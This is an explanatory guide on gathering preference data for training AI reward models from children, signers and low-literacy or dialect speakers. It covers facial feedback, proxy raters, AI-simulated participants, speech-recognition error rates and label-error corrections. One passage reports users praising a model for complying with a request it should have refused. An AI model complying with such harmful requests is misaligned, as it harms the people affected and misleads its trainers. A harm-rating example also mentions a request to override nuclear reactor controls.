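| After two of the pairs, ask: "What made you pick that one?" | The reason is the voice, the card or a friend's choice | Record the answers again, or move the children apart |
| Repeat two pairs in the opposite order. | Across the group, only about half the choices match the first ones | Treat the choices as guesses and do not train on them |
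| Explain what will happen to the choices, then let the child put the sheet in a "keep" box or a bin. | Every child uses the box without a pause | Ask what "keep" means, and explain again if necessary |

One child who picks the last answer in all six pairs may have done so by chance, since a child who guesses will do this in one of every 64 sessions on average. If three children in a class of 30 do it, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the answers are probably too long for them to remember.

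## Using observed reactions, relatives or AI models as substitutes

Children under about five cannot reliably choose between two spoken answers, and reaching signers or adults who read little can take weeks of filming and travel. Developers therefore have good reason to look for substitutes, such as watching how people react, asking a parent or another proxy rater, or prompting an AI model to answer as a member of the group. Each can help prepare a study or add to its results, but there is little evidence that any can replace people who can choose for themselves.

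### Learning reward from a face

People react to what they see and hear without being asked. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that only 1–3% of chatbot users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A person who cannot read or write, or who is too polite to call an answer bad, might still frown at it.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, showed how software could learn from such reactions:

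1. Choose events of known value. Participants watched a simulated taxi gain 6 points for collecting a passenger, lose 1 for hitting a roadblock and lose 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on its score, so the researchers knew which events they should welcome.
2. Film the viewers. Seventeen people watched three runs each, knowing that the researchers were recording their reactions but not why.
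3. Turn the video into numbers. Software measured small facial movements and the position of the head, then detected nods and headshakes.
4. Train a neural network to predict each event's value from the viewer's face around that moment, including the seconds after it, because reactions lag.
5. Combine the predictions. The three events can be ranked in six ways. The program starts by treating all six as equally likely, then raises the probability of the rankings that fit the reactions.
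6. Let the taxi follow the most probable ranking, and keep updating it.

A single facial reaction is weak evidence of what someone prefers, so it helps to combine many. If each reaction is 1.2 times as probable under the true ranking as under a rival, one reaction gives odds of 1.2 to 1 in favor of the true ranking, while 20 independent reactions give odds of 38 to 1. But a rater who hears two answers once may react only once or twice.

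With ten new viewers, the taxi outscored random driving in nine sessions, but random driving is easy to beat. Six of the researchers also tried to rank the events by watching the viewers' faces, and only one did clearly better than chance. The task was easier than judging advice, because a viewer knows immediately that a crash is bad, while a parent may not know for days whether advice about a fever was good.

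### Why expressions are hard to read

Later systems work much better on people included in their training data. For *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues filmed people watching videos, some of which showed a person or robot making a mistake. With new people, the best model detected reactions to mistakes with 61% accuracy from an ordinary camera and 66% from cameras worn at the neck, compared with about 58% for always answering "no mistake". Training on 5% of a person's own footage raised accuracy to 79% and 85%, respectively. But that footage came from random points in the recordings, so the test may have included moments right next to the training examples.

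The same problem affects the 93.5% accuracy that Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) report in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*. They shuffled each person's frames before splitting them into training and test sets, and did not test on new people. They also labelled every frame after the robot's first error as an error, so a model could score well by detecting that someone looked more tired than at the start.

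People may not show their reactions. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), 40 people discussed recipes with a robot and pressed a button whenever it seemed to make a mistake. The face-reading model predicted the button presses no better than chance, although the same design worked on clips of obvious confusion. Seventeen people who watched some of the exchanges without sound were right 56% of the time, while always answering "no mistake" would have been right 70% of the time. The button may partly explain the lack of visible reactions, because people who can report a mistake have less need to frown at it.

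Even when people react, the meaning can be unclear. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway and saw reactions to 42 of its 43 errors. People smiled at 60% of the errors, but they also smiled when there was no error in 62% of interactions. Stepping in to help was a clearer sign of an error, since people did it in 44% of errors and never at other times.

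Signers are especially easy to misread. Cui's team found that raised eyebrows, frowns, nods and headshakes were useful for inferring what viewers wanted. But signers also use several of these as grammar, so a system trained on hearing people could mistake a signed question for surprise.

For written chatbot answers, reading behaviour is a more direct clue. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam gaze of 59 crowdworkers. Models that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55% of the time, and adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. People tended to spend longer on answers they liked. But someone who reads with difficulty may linger because an answer is hard, and someone listening to an answer produces no reading behaviour to record. The nearest equivalent in speech is a request for a replay, which could mean either interest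 or confusion.

The law also limits these methods. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The act counts satisfaction and amusement as emotions, so calling the output "reward" would probably not avoid the ban. A classroom test of a homework helper could break the law if it inferred emotions from children's faces, but not if it asked them to place a sticker. The ban may also apply to paid raters, since their rating may count as work. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a company developing a product should not rely on that exemption.

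Even where the method is legal, people need to know that a system is using a camera to interpret their reactions. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could use the method without consent, for instance to infer people's beliefs from their reactions to political messages. A safer design also lets people speak up. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a robot that watches faces and listens for reactions, and also lets users report errors aloud.

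### Feedback in ordinary conversation

A user who corrects an answer in words leaves much clearer evidence than one who smiles. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for five kinds of feedback in chat logs: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining the fix, asking for something missing, and giving praise. They found 101 examples in 223 English conversations, and only nine were praise.

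To find more feedback, they gave a language model each conversation and definitions of the five kinds. The model quoted any feedback it found and named its kind. A short program then checked that the user had written the quoted words. Each remaining remark serves as a label for the answer before it, and a correction also shows what was wrong with that answer.

The extraction made many errors. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model marked 134 remarks as feedback, but only 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real ones. On a much larger collection it produced about 174,000 examples, of which about 75,000 were real feedback if it was equally accurate there. When three small models were trained on the praised answers, a human judge preferred the trained version in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the original versions had no chat training, so almost any conversation data might have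 improved them.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of complaints to write better training answers helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Praise was also a poor guide, because it tended to follow slightly more toxic requests, and some users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

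*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), by the 2024 team, argues that using AI judges had obscured the value of complaints. The team planted errors in 2,000 answers and asked two models to improve the answers. Simulated feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the stronger model and from 43% to 78% for the weaker one. With 1,000 real complaints, the rates rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. The figures for real complaints are less certain, because an AI model decided whether each fix had worked and agreed only weakly with a human checker (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.24).

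In cases where only the model that saw the feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two answers should always have preferred the fixed one. With planted errors, it did so in 55% of cases for the stronger model and 81% for the weaker one. With real complaints, it did so in 34% and 54%. Developers who ignore a complaint and ask an AI judge instead can therefore miss problems that the user noticed.

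These logs contain only typed English, but the approach could also work for speech or signing. The children who corrected their talking toys gave this kind of feedback, and a phone service could, with permission, save a caller's corrections, such as "No, I asked about goats". People may find it easier to talk when they are with others. With the coffee robot, people on their own made informative comments on 15% of errors, compared with 96% for groups. But the earlier cautions about privacy and influence in groups still apply.

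Some complaints also apply only to the person who makes them. The 2026 study judged that just 48% of the real complaints should affect answers to other users. A request to make a recipe vegan, for example, does not mean every recipe should be vegan.

### Parents and other adults

Parents are the best placed to answer for someone else because they have known their child for years. Health researchers already rely on parents' answers when children are too young to give their own. When children are older, researchers can compare the children's answers with the parents'.

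How well different people's reports about the same person agree depends on the question. Zhou, Roberts and Horgan (2008) combined studies of pain and found a correlation of 0.64 between children's and parents' ratings. De Los Reyes and colleagues (2015) combined 341 studies in which parents, teachers and children reported on a child's mental health. Across all pairings, the average correlation was 0.30 for outward behaviour such as aggression and 0.25 for inner problems such as worry. In a 2001 review of children's quality of life, Eiser and Morse likewise found better agreement on physical functioning than on emotional or social life.

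These correlations are weaker than they may sound. If scores follow a bell curve, two people's scores fall on the same side of the average about 72% of the time with a correlation of 0.64 and about 58% of the time with a correlation of 0.25, compared with 50% by guessing. Parents can probably see that a child is in pain more easily than they can see that an explanation was boring or confusing, but no study appears to have compared parents' and children's choices between the same AI answers.

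Adults can take over the whole feedback process, as they did for KIDLlama, a model trained to answer children aged 7 to 11. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) compared its answers with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, a larger model. A parent, an expecting parent and a non-parent each judged 90 pairs of answers and preferred KIDLlama's in 53, 56 and 53 of them, respectively, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.452). In separate blinded comparisons, a child psychologist and another reviewer trained in psychology also preferred KIDLlama, citing its empathy and clarity.

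The KIDLlama paper reports no child taking part at any stage. An adult wrote the test questions after reading online posts about what children ask. An AI model played the child in longer conversations, and adults checked whether it sounded like one. The results are therefore good evidence that adults consider KIDLlama's answers suitable for children, but don't show whether children understand or like those answers.

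Adults were the right judges of safety in the questions on self-harm, grooming and bullying. But they also chose between different tones and explanations, and children aged 7 to 11 could have made that choice once the adults had removed any unsafe answers.

A single adult can also be a poor guide to other adults. When three people from each of four countries judged how well answers suited their culture, one Nigerian annotator called most pairs a tie and preferred KIDLlama in only 6%, while the other two preferred it in 60% and 62%. A developer who had recruited only the first annotator would have learned almost nothing about which answers others preferred.

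There is even less evidence about relatives who answer for adults. A son who reads letters aloud for his mother may know which topics worry her, but he can skim an answer that she would have to listen to and remember. A signer's hearing relative has a similar advantage. Interpreters should pass on the signer's choice; if they guess it, they become proxy raters.

### AI models that answer as someone else

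An AI model can quickly answer many questions on a person's behalf, and fairly accurately if it has enough information about them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The model matched participants' answers about 85% as well as participants matched their own answers when they repeated the survey two weeks later. When the model had only demographic details, the figure was about 71%.

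The interviews were spoken, so someone who reads little could take part. But the developer would still have to find that person and ask for two hours of their time. At the pace of the listeners in Broukhim's study, a person could rate about 50 pairs of answers in that time, though not in one sitting.

Later results were weaker. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing Americans with AI versions built from detailed personal data. The AI versions matched 75% of people's answers, no better than versions given only demographic details, and the correlation between real and simulated answers was only about 0.2. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which suggests they would be less accurate for adults who had little schooling.

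In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When asked to speak as a member of a group, the models often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members. Their answers also varied less than real people's.

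Both problems are probably worse for groups with little text online. Outsiders write most of the available text about adults who cannot write, and very little of what signers say to one another in sign is written down. Reduced variety also distorts training by making a mild preference look nearly unanimous. If 60% of a group prefers answer A to answer B, A leads by 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A simulated group that chooses A 95% of the time would raise that lead to 2.94.

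No published test appears to compare simulated signers or low-literacy users with real ones on choices between AI answers, and the 2026 evidence does not fill this gap. In the KIDLlama project, adults rated 70% of the simulated child's questions as clearly childlike, but nobody compared them with questions from real children. Samiksha's raters and GPT-4o chose different winners. Newer models may do better, so developers should test the model they plan to use.

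Even an accurate simulation cannot object to the questions or withdraw consent, as real participants can. A simulated panel also cannot hold authority in Coyne's sense, because it represents nobody.

### When to use a substitute

How much a substitute is allowed to do should depend on what happens if it is wrong. The following rule is inferred from the evidence above.

| Role | When it is acceptable | What people still do |
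|---|---|---|
| Screen items, for example by removing unsafe or nearly identical answers | Errors are easy to catch | Rate the remaining items and check a sample of the removed ones |
| Supplement answers, for example by suggesting reasons or choosing which pairs to ask about next | It predicts the group's choices better than a simple rule does, and the developer labels its output separately | Make the choices that decide the result |
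| Replace answers | The person cannot answer in any form, the decision belongs to someone else, or the substitute matches people about as often as they match themselves | Repeat the comparison for new topics, groups or models |

A parent may answer for a three-year-old if the developer records the answer as the parent's, but should not answer for a nine-year-old who can show a preference by placing a sticker.

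Before using a substitute for more than screening, a developer can run a small side-by-side test:

1. Choose six pairs of answers on the topics the study will cover. Record the substitute's choices before anyone else rates them.
2. Ask 25 people from the group to judge the six pairs in speech, sign or pictures. Repeat two pairs later in the opposite order. This gives 150 first choices and 50 repeats.
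3. If the substitute is a parent, ask separately, out of the child's hearing, "Which would your child choose?" and "Which would you want your child to get?" Only the first answer predicts the child's preference.
4. Count how often people repeat their own choice. Suppose they do so 40 times out of 50, or 80%. A perfect substitute would match their first choices about 89% of the time, because random slips would affect only one side of the comparison.
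5. Compare the substitute with a simple rule, such as always choosing the shorter answer. If the substitute matches 64% of choices and the rule matches 62%, the substitute has added almost nothing. With 150 choices, each figure has a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points.
6. Look separately at the pairs where most people rejected the substitute's choice, and ask a few of them why. If their reasons have something in common, such as an answer being too long to remember, the substitute will probably make the same mistake throughout the study.

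## Turning spoken and signed answers into training data

To train a reward model, a developer needs a record of the prompt, the two outputs and which one the rater preferred. A key press provides the rater's choice almost directly, but a spoken or signed answer may first have to be recognized, translated and interpreted. An error at any of these steps can reverse the recorded preference, with nothing in the final file to show it. Software makes more of these errors with seldom-written languages, dialects and children's voices, so the people researchers worked hardest to include can have the least influence on the model.

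### One answer, from recording to label

Suppose a Maithili speaker in northern India listens by phone to two answers to a question about her neighbour's goats. The first advises her to talk to the neighbour alone, and the second to ask an older person to step in. When the caller asks which she prefers, she says, "The first is good, but she would think I had come to quarrel. I would ask my aunt."

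1. The phone system saves the recording with her language, the pair's number and the order of the answers. The first answer she heard was output B in the developer's files. Without the order, nobody could tell which output "the first" means.
2. Speech recognition software or a native speaker turns the recording into Maithili text. If the clip ends early, only "The first is good" may survive.
3. A translator puts the text into English. The translation may keep the compliment but lose the tone that made it a polite refusal.
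4. A person or a language model reads off the choice and the reason. A program that searches for "first" or "second" would get the choice wrong. A careful reader would infer that she prefers the second answer, since her aunt is an older person, but she hasn't actually said so.
5. The caller confirms: "You would rather get the second answer, asking an older person. Is that right?"
6. The developer stores the label, "output A beat output B", with her reason and a note of the exact recordings she heard.

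The note matters because she judged spoken Maithili. If the developer attaches her label to the English originals, the model is trained as though she would have made the same choice between them.

Translation is risky because a preference can depend on a small word such as "not" or "but". A Maithili speaker should therefore identify the user's choice from the original recording, so that only the reason for it is translated. If the developer also plans to train on the reasons, the team should check a sample of the translations by translating them back into Maithili.

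### Three ways to record an answer

| Design | What it offers | Where errors enter | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a closed choice by key, touch or one spoken word | A label without transcription or translation | Wrong keys, misrecognised words, options that do not fit | A "neither" option, and a test of the exact answer words |
| Transcribe free speech or signing and extract a label | Reasons, and answers that fit none of the options | Recognition, translation and interpretation | Good software or native speakers, and confirmation by the rater |
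| Train on the audio or video itself | Tone, hesitation and facial grammar, with no need for agreed spelling | The model may pick up on accent, noise or appearance instead of opinion | Many recordings with known choices, and consent to train on them |

The best default is to have users choose the label from fixed options, with an optional voice note or signed video for the reason. Extracting labels from open-ended speech adds errors even when the transcript is perfect. When Don-Yehiya's team used a language model to find feedback in typed English chats, more than half of the remarks it marked as feedback were not feedback.

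Human transcribers avoid the errors of automatic recognition, but some languages have very few people who can write them confidently. If a study only needs to record which answer the rater preferred, a native speaker can listen and press a key for that answer without needing to know how to write the language.

Training on recordings still requires closed choices, because the model has to learn from recordings whose meaning is already known. The reward model in *SDiaReward* learned from audio of the conversations being judged, not of raters' replies. A model trained on recorded replies can also perform badly with someone new, as the systems that read people's faces did. For now, this design suits research better than routine collection. It also makes it harder for raters to withdraw, since their voice or face becomes part of the training data.

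### How well software recognises these voices

Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversations in 15 languages, and accepted different spellings of the same word. *Nufo* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026) gathered 174 hours of Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, and trained existing models further on it. Two papers studied children's speech. *KIRA* (2026), which is about a reading test, compared seven systems on MyST, a public collection, and *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) used two Dutch collections.

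| Speech | Most accurate system in the test | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Bhojpuri | Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Maithili | Indic Conformer | 24.7% | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Ewe | Whisper, with further training | 38.0% | Keli and colleagues |
| Children, MyST | Parakeet, with further training | 8.8% | *KIRA* |
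| Dutch children, JASMIN | Whisper, with further training | 5.5% | *Transcribing Children's Speech* |
| Dutch children, DART | Whisper, with further training | 70.4% | *Transcribing Children's Speech* |

The choice of system can matter as much as the language. On MyST, error rates before further training were 38.1% for OpenAI's Whisper and 13.9% for Nvidia's Parakeet. In Gujarati, they were 12.8% for Sarvam Audio and 295.9% for GPT-4o Mini Transcribe. Bhogale and colleagues attribute the 295.9% rate to the system failing to identify the language and inventing words.

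Error rates also vary widely among speakers of the same language, which a single average does not show. Error rates were 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region, while the best system averaged 17.2% for the language. Differences by income were small, but contributors joined through a large digital platform and had to pass a screening task, so the benchmark probably includes few adults with limited literacy.

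Short clips are harder to recognise. Amazon's system had an error rate of 10.5% on clips longer than five seconds and 18.7% on clips shorter than two, and a one-word answer is a very short clip. But recognition is easier when the software only has to distinguish "cup" from "spoon" than when it could output any word. A study should choose answer words that sound very different in the local language, then measure how often the software confuses them.

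Meta's model covers far more languages. *Omnilingual ASR* reports that the model got no more than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of 1,570 languages. In languages with less than ten hours of training recordings, the average character error rate was 18.0%. In languages left out of training, the error rate was 14.4% when the model received ten transcribed recordings as examples.

These figures look better than word error rates partly because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. A version of the model that had never been trained on German transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas komt als nekstes". About a quarter of the characters and three of the four words are wrong, but a German speaker could work out the meaning. For a language without settled spelling, a high word error rate may therefore make a transcript seem worse than it is. But real conversation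 is also hard to transcribe. When Bhogale's team ran the same family of models on Indian telephone conversations, the largest model had word error rates of 13.7% in Hindi, 52.0% in Malayalam and 72.6% in Odia.

Dialects of well-supported languages have similar problems. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites an older test in which five commercial systems had average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers in the United States. It also cites work on Jamaican Patois, in which further training cut Whisper's error rate from 89% to 30%. A formula from that work implies that doubling the training recordings lowers the error rate by about 17%, so halving the error rate would take roughly 13 times as many recordings. A rating study usually can't collect that many, so it should plan for the errors its existing speech recognition makes.

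Published scores may not predict how a system will do in a new study. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) found that conversation is generally harder than read speech, but some models did better on conversation in Swahili and Kinyarwanda, probably because they had trained on similar recordings. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compares 52 models across 39 African languages, which can help a team draw up a shortlist. The team should then test those systems on about an hour of its own recordings.

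### Google's sign-to-text model

An explanation in ASL needs translation as well as recognition. SL2T (sign-language-to-text), which Google released in August 2026, does both in one step, turning the signer's movements into English without glosses. Unlike SignGPT, it does not produce signing. According to Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026), software on the phone tracks points on the signer's body and sends only their positions to a server. Google trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL.

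SL2T scored 70 on FLEURS-ASL, a test of translation from ASL into English. The score uses BLEURT, which measures how closely a translation matches the meaning of a reference, not the percentage of sentences translated correctly. A human baseline from 2024 scored 64.6 on single sentences from the same benchmark, though perhaps not the same sentences. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) reports 30.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49.4 for a specialised model, Uni-Sign, but on a different test, so these scores show only roughly how far SL2T has advanced.

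Google's own examples include errors that could change the reason a rater gives. SL2T turned a "bird of prey" with claws into a creature that "eats grey" and has no claws. Google lists rare signs and rapid fingerspelling among the remaining difficulties, and signers often fingerspell names, such as those of medicines.

Glenn (2026) reports in *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'* that SL2T is not meant for important matters. A single comment on a recipe is low-stakes, but consent, withdrawal, a complaint about dangerous health advice, and a large set of comments that will train a medical chatbot are not. A study could let raters make their choice by touching a video, use SL2T to draft translations of their signed reasons, and have a Deaf signer correct the drafts.

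Raters can check SL2T's output only if they read English. Google discards the original video immediately, which protects privacy but means a second signer cannot check the translation against it. Researchers who want to audit translations must film the answers separately, with permission. Access is still limited. SL2T launched on the Pixel 11, and Schenck (2026) reports in *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola* that it reached other recent phones on 1 December. Many researchers would therefore have to lend phones to raters.

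### What wrong labels cost

Let p be the share of raters who prefer output A, and e the fraction of labels that errors flip at random. The recorded share for A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If a share p = 0.70 of people prefer A and a share e = 0.15 of labels flip, the recorded share preferring A is 0.595 + 0.045 = 0.64. The first term counts people who prefer A and whose labels stay correct, and the second counts people who prefer B but whose labels flip. A's lead on the Bradley–Terry scale shrinks from 0.85 to 0.58, a loss of about a third. Recruiting more raters does not restore the lead, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the 0.64.

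The errors also reduce the group's influence. If 100 raters prefer A by 70 to 30, A leads by 40 votes. If 15% of the labels flip, the expected split is 64 to 36, a lead of 28. Seventy raters with the same 70% preference for A and no errors would produce the same lead. In general, if a fraction e of the labels flip, the group's expected lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e.

This can decide the result when two groups are the same size. Suppose 70% of fluent speakers prefer A, 70% of dialect speakers prefer B, and recognition makes errors only with the dialect speakers. Without those errors, the two groups' preferences would cancel out.

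| Dialect speakers' labels that flip | Recorded share for A, both groups together | A's lead on the Bradley–Terry scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 5% | 51% | 0.04 |
| 15% | 53% | 0.12 |
| 30% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |

In the last row, the dialect speakers' labels are pure noise, and the fluent speakers' preference decides the result alone.

Missing labels reduce a group's influence further. If software returns nothing usable for 20 of the 100 dialect speakers and flips 15% of the remaining labels, the group has the influence of 56 raters. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that word error rate cannot measure this exclusion, because a system that does not support a language such as Wolof or Igbo may produce no output to score.

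Word error rate differs from e because many wrong words leave the choice intact, while one missing "not" can reverse it. Suppose a choice depends on two words, and errors affect each word independently. Both words would be transcribed correctly 90% of the time at Hindi's 5% error rate, but only 56% of the time at 25%, which is close to the rate for Maithili. Some of the answers with errors would become unclear instead of reversed, so a study has to count wrong labels directly.

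Transcription errors that favour one answer can create a false preference. If software transcribes 15% of spoken "seconds" as "first" but never the reverse, two equally good outputs would appear to split raters 57.5% to 42.5%. Playing each output first for half the raters removes that false lead, but the errors then have the same effect as reversing 7.5% of answers at random.

### Checking the labels

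The first check is to read the choice back while the rater is still there. If this corrects four errors in five, the error rate e falls from 15% to 3%, and A's lead in the example recovers from 0.58 to 0.79. The confirmation should describe the answer as well as its position, as in "the second answer, asking an older person". For signers, the team can film a confirmation for each possible choice, because there are only a few choices.

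Raters may agree with a wrong read-back out of politeness. During practice, the interviewer can say, "I sometimes get this wrong, so please correct me," and then read back the wrong choice on purpose. Anyone who doesn't correct it needs another practice round. If many raters still accept wrong read-backs, the interviewer should ask them to choose again instead of asking whether the record is right.

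For the second check, a native speaker or signer who has not seen the recorded labels listens to or watches a random sample of answers and notes each choice. Someone else settles any disagreements with the recorded labels. If 30 of 200 labels prove wrong, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a margin of about five percentage points. Key presses leave no recording to audit, so researchers can ask some raters to say or sign their choice as well.

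Teams should report these errors separately for each language, dialect, age group and way of answering, because an average can hide a serious problem in one group. If labels are wrong for 2% of 900 Hindi speakers and 30% of 100 Maithili speakers, the overall rate is only 4.8%. Children should be divided into finer groups than "under 18". *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found that software made more errors with children than with adults in the same datasets, and still more with children who had more severe signs of autism. Teams should also report how many answers produced no label.

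If a team knows a group's error rate e, it can estimate the true share by subtracting e from the recorded share and dividing by 1 − 2e. In the example, (0.64 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.70. A developer can make the same adjustment during training by replacing the predicted probability P of each recorded choice with P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e, using that group's error rate. This correction is separate from any decision to give a group extra weight.

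The correction is only as accurate as the audit, and it assumes that the flips are random. If the true error rate is somewhere between 10% and 20%, the corrected share is somewhere between 68% and 73%. At error rates near 50%, the formula divides by almost zero and the labels contain almost no information about the preference. In that case, the team should return to the recordings or ask the raters again with keys or objects.

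## How many raters to ask, how to check them and how to weight them

Even when every label is correct, one person's choice is weak evidence of what a group prefers. Researchers have to ask enough people, then decide how to handle raters who contradict themselves and groups that disagree with each other.

### How many raters each answer needs

The Spearman–Brown formula, from 1910, predicts how reliable an average becomes as a study adds raters. If one person's ratings have reliability r, the average of k people's ratings has reliability

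kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Broukhim and colleagues measured an r of 0.31 among people who heard chatbot answers. With that value, the formula gives a reliability of 0.64 for four raters and 0.80 for nine. By the same formula, a study needs 4(1 − r)/r raters, rounded up, to reach a reliability of 0.80. For a different target reliability t, t/(1 − t) replaces the 4.

| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.70 | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
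|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 14 | 23 | 51 |
| 0.31 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The top row is probably the most realistic for preference training. The 0.31 describes scores for single answers. When the same listeners chose between two answers, their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.16. If that figure can be treated as r, a reliability of 0.80 takes 22 raters per pair, or 16 to 33 given the uncertainty in the estimate.

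Other groups may agree more or less than these listeners, so a study should estimate r in a pilot. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing, plans to have people rate 30 drawings first and use the result to set the number of raters per drawing, up to a maximum of 25. It also checks that this number would still be enough if the true r were at the low end of the pilot's range.

The formula assumes that additional raters resemble the first ones. Adding readers makes the average a more reliable measure only of what readers think. To learn what signers and low-literacy users each prefer, a study needs the full number of raters from each group.

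With a fixed budget, more raters per pair means fewer pairs, and researchers disagree about which is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were more consistent when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than rating more items fewer times each.

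The best number of raters per item depends partly on what the study measures. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that studies typically use three to five. On a set of chatbot conversations, measures of the full spread of opinion worked best with about 100 raters per item. On a set of social media comments, one rater per comment was enough for measures based on the most common answer. A developer training a general reward model can therefore use many pairs with few raters each, while an auditor checking whether signers and readers disagree should use fewer pairs and about 20 raters from each group.

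The total number of raters matters too, because a harsh rater is harsh on every item. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments, the number of ratings needed for one measure rose from 500 to 2,500. In the Indian speech study, Anand and colleagues needed about 100 raters before the ranking of seven systems settled, and even then the scores of similar systems were uncertain.

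### What low agreement can mean

Raters may disagree because they want different things, because the task confuses some of them, or because they have no settled preference between the two answers. Asking the same raters again can help distinguish these causes.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters beyond chance was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters applied different standards, but each did so consistently. When they saw some pairs again much later, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point.

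In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three people scored how subjective texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, no two raters' scores had a correlation stronger than 0.24. When two of the raters scored those texts again, their correlation was 0.68. Much of the initial disagreement was therefore not a lasting difference of opinion. The improvement may look larger than it was, because the researchers seem to have chosen some of these texts for their large initial disagreements.

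Asking for reasons can also expose mistakes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labeled how pairs of sentences were related, explained their labels, and later checked their own and each other's explanations. The number of items with several accepted labels fell after people checked their own explanations, and fell again after they checked each other's. In a spoken study, researchers could play back a rater's reason and ask whether it still explains the choice.

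### When an answer is not a preference

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether people's answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

Their paper places answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes are answers people give to be cooperative even though they have no opinion. Constructed preferences fall in between. People form them on the spot from whatever stands out, and they contain some information but may change with the setting. Genuine preferences stay fairly stable over time and across different wordings. The paper separates all of these from measurement artifacts, which are answers produced by a faulty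 or misunderstood task.

| Consistency test | What the rater does | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Judges the same item again later | A non-attitude |
| Wording | Judges the same content in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | Judges the same two answers in reverse order | Careless choosing or a habit of picking one position |
| Related items | Judges different items that involve the same value | No coherent view, or a real view that is still unsettled |

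A rater can pass all four tests without answering the intended question. For example, someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" can rate repeated items consistently while other raters judge how informative an answer is. Interviewing raters can reveal such differences in interpretation.

Ghafouri and colleagues first searched PRISM for people who had rated the same reply from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive. These cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers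 selected them for inconsistency. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about a given reply.

They then used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

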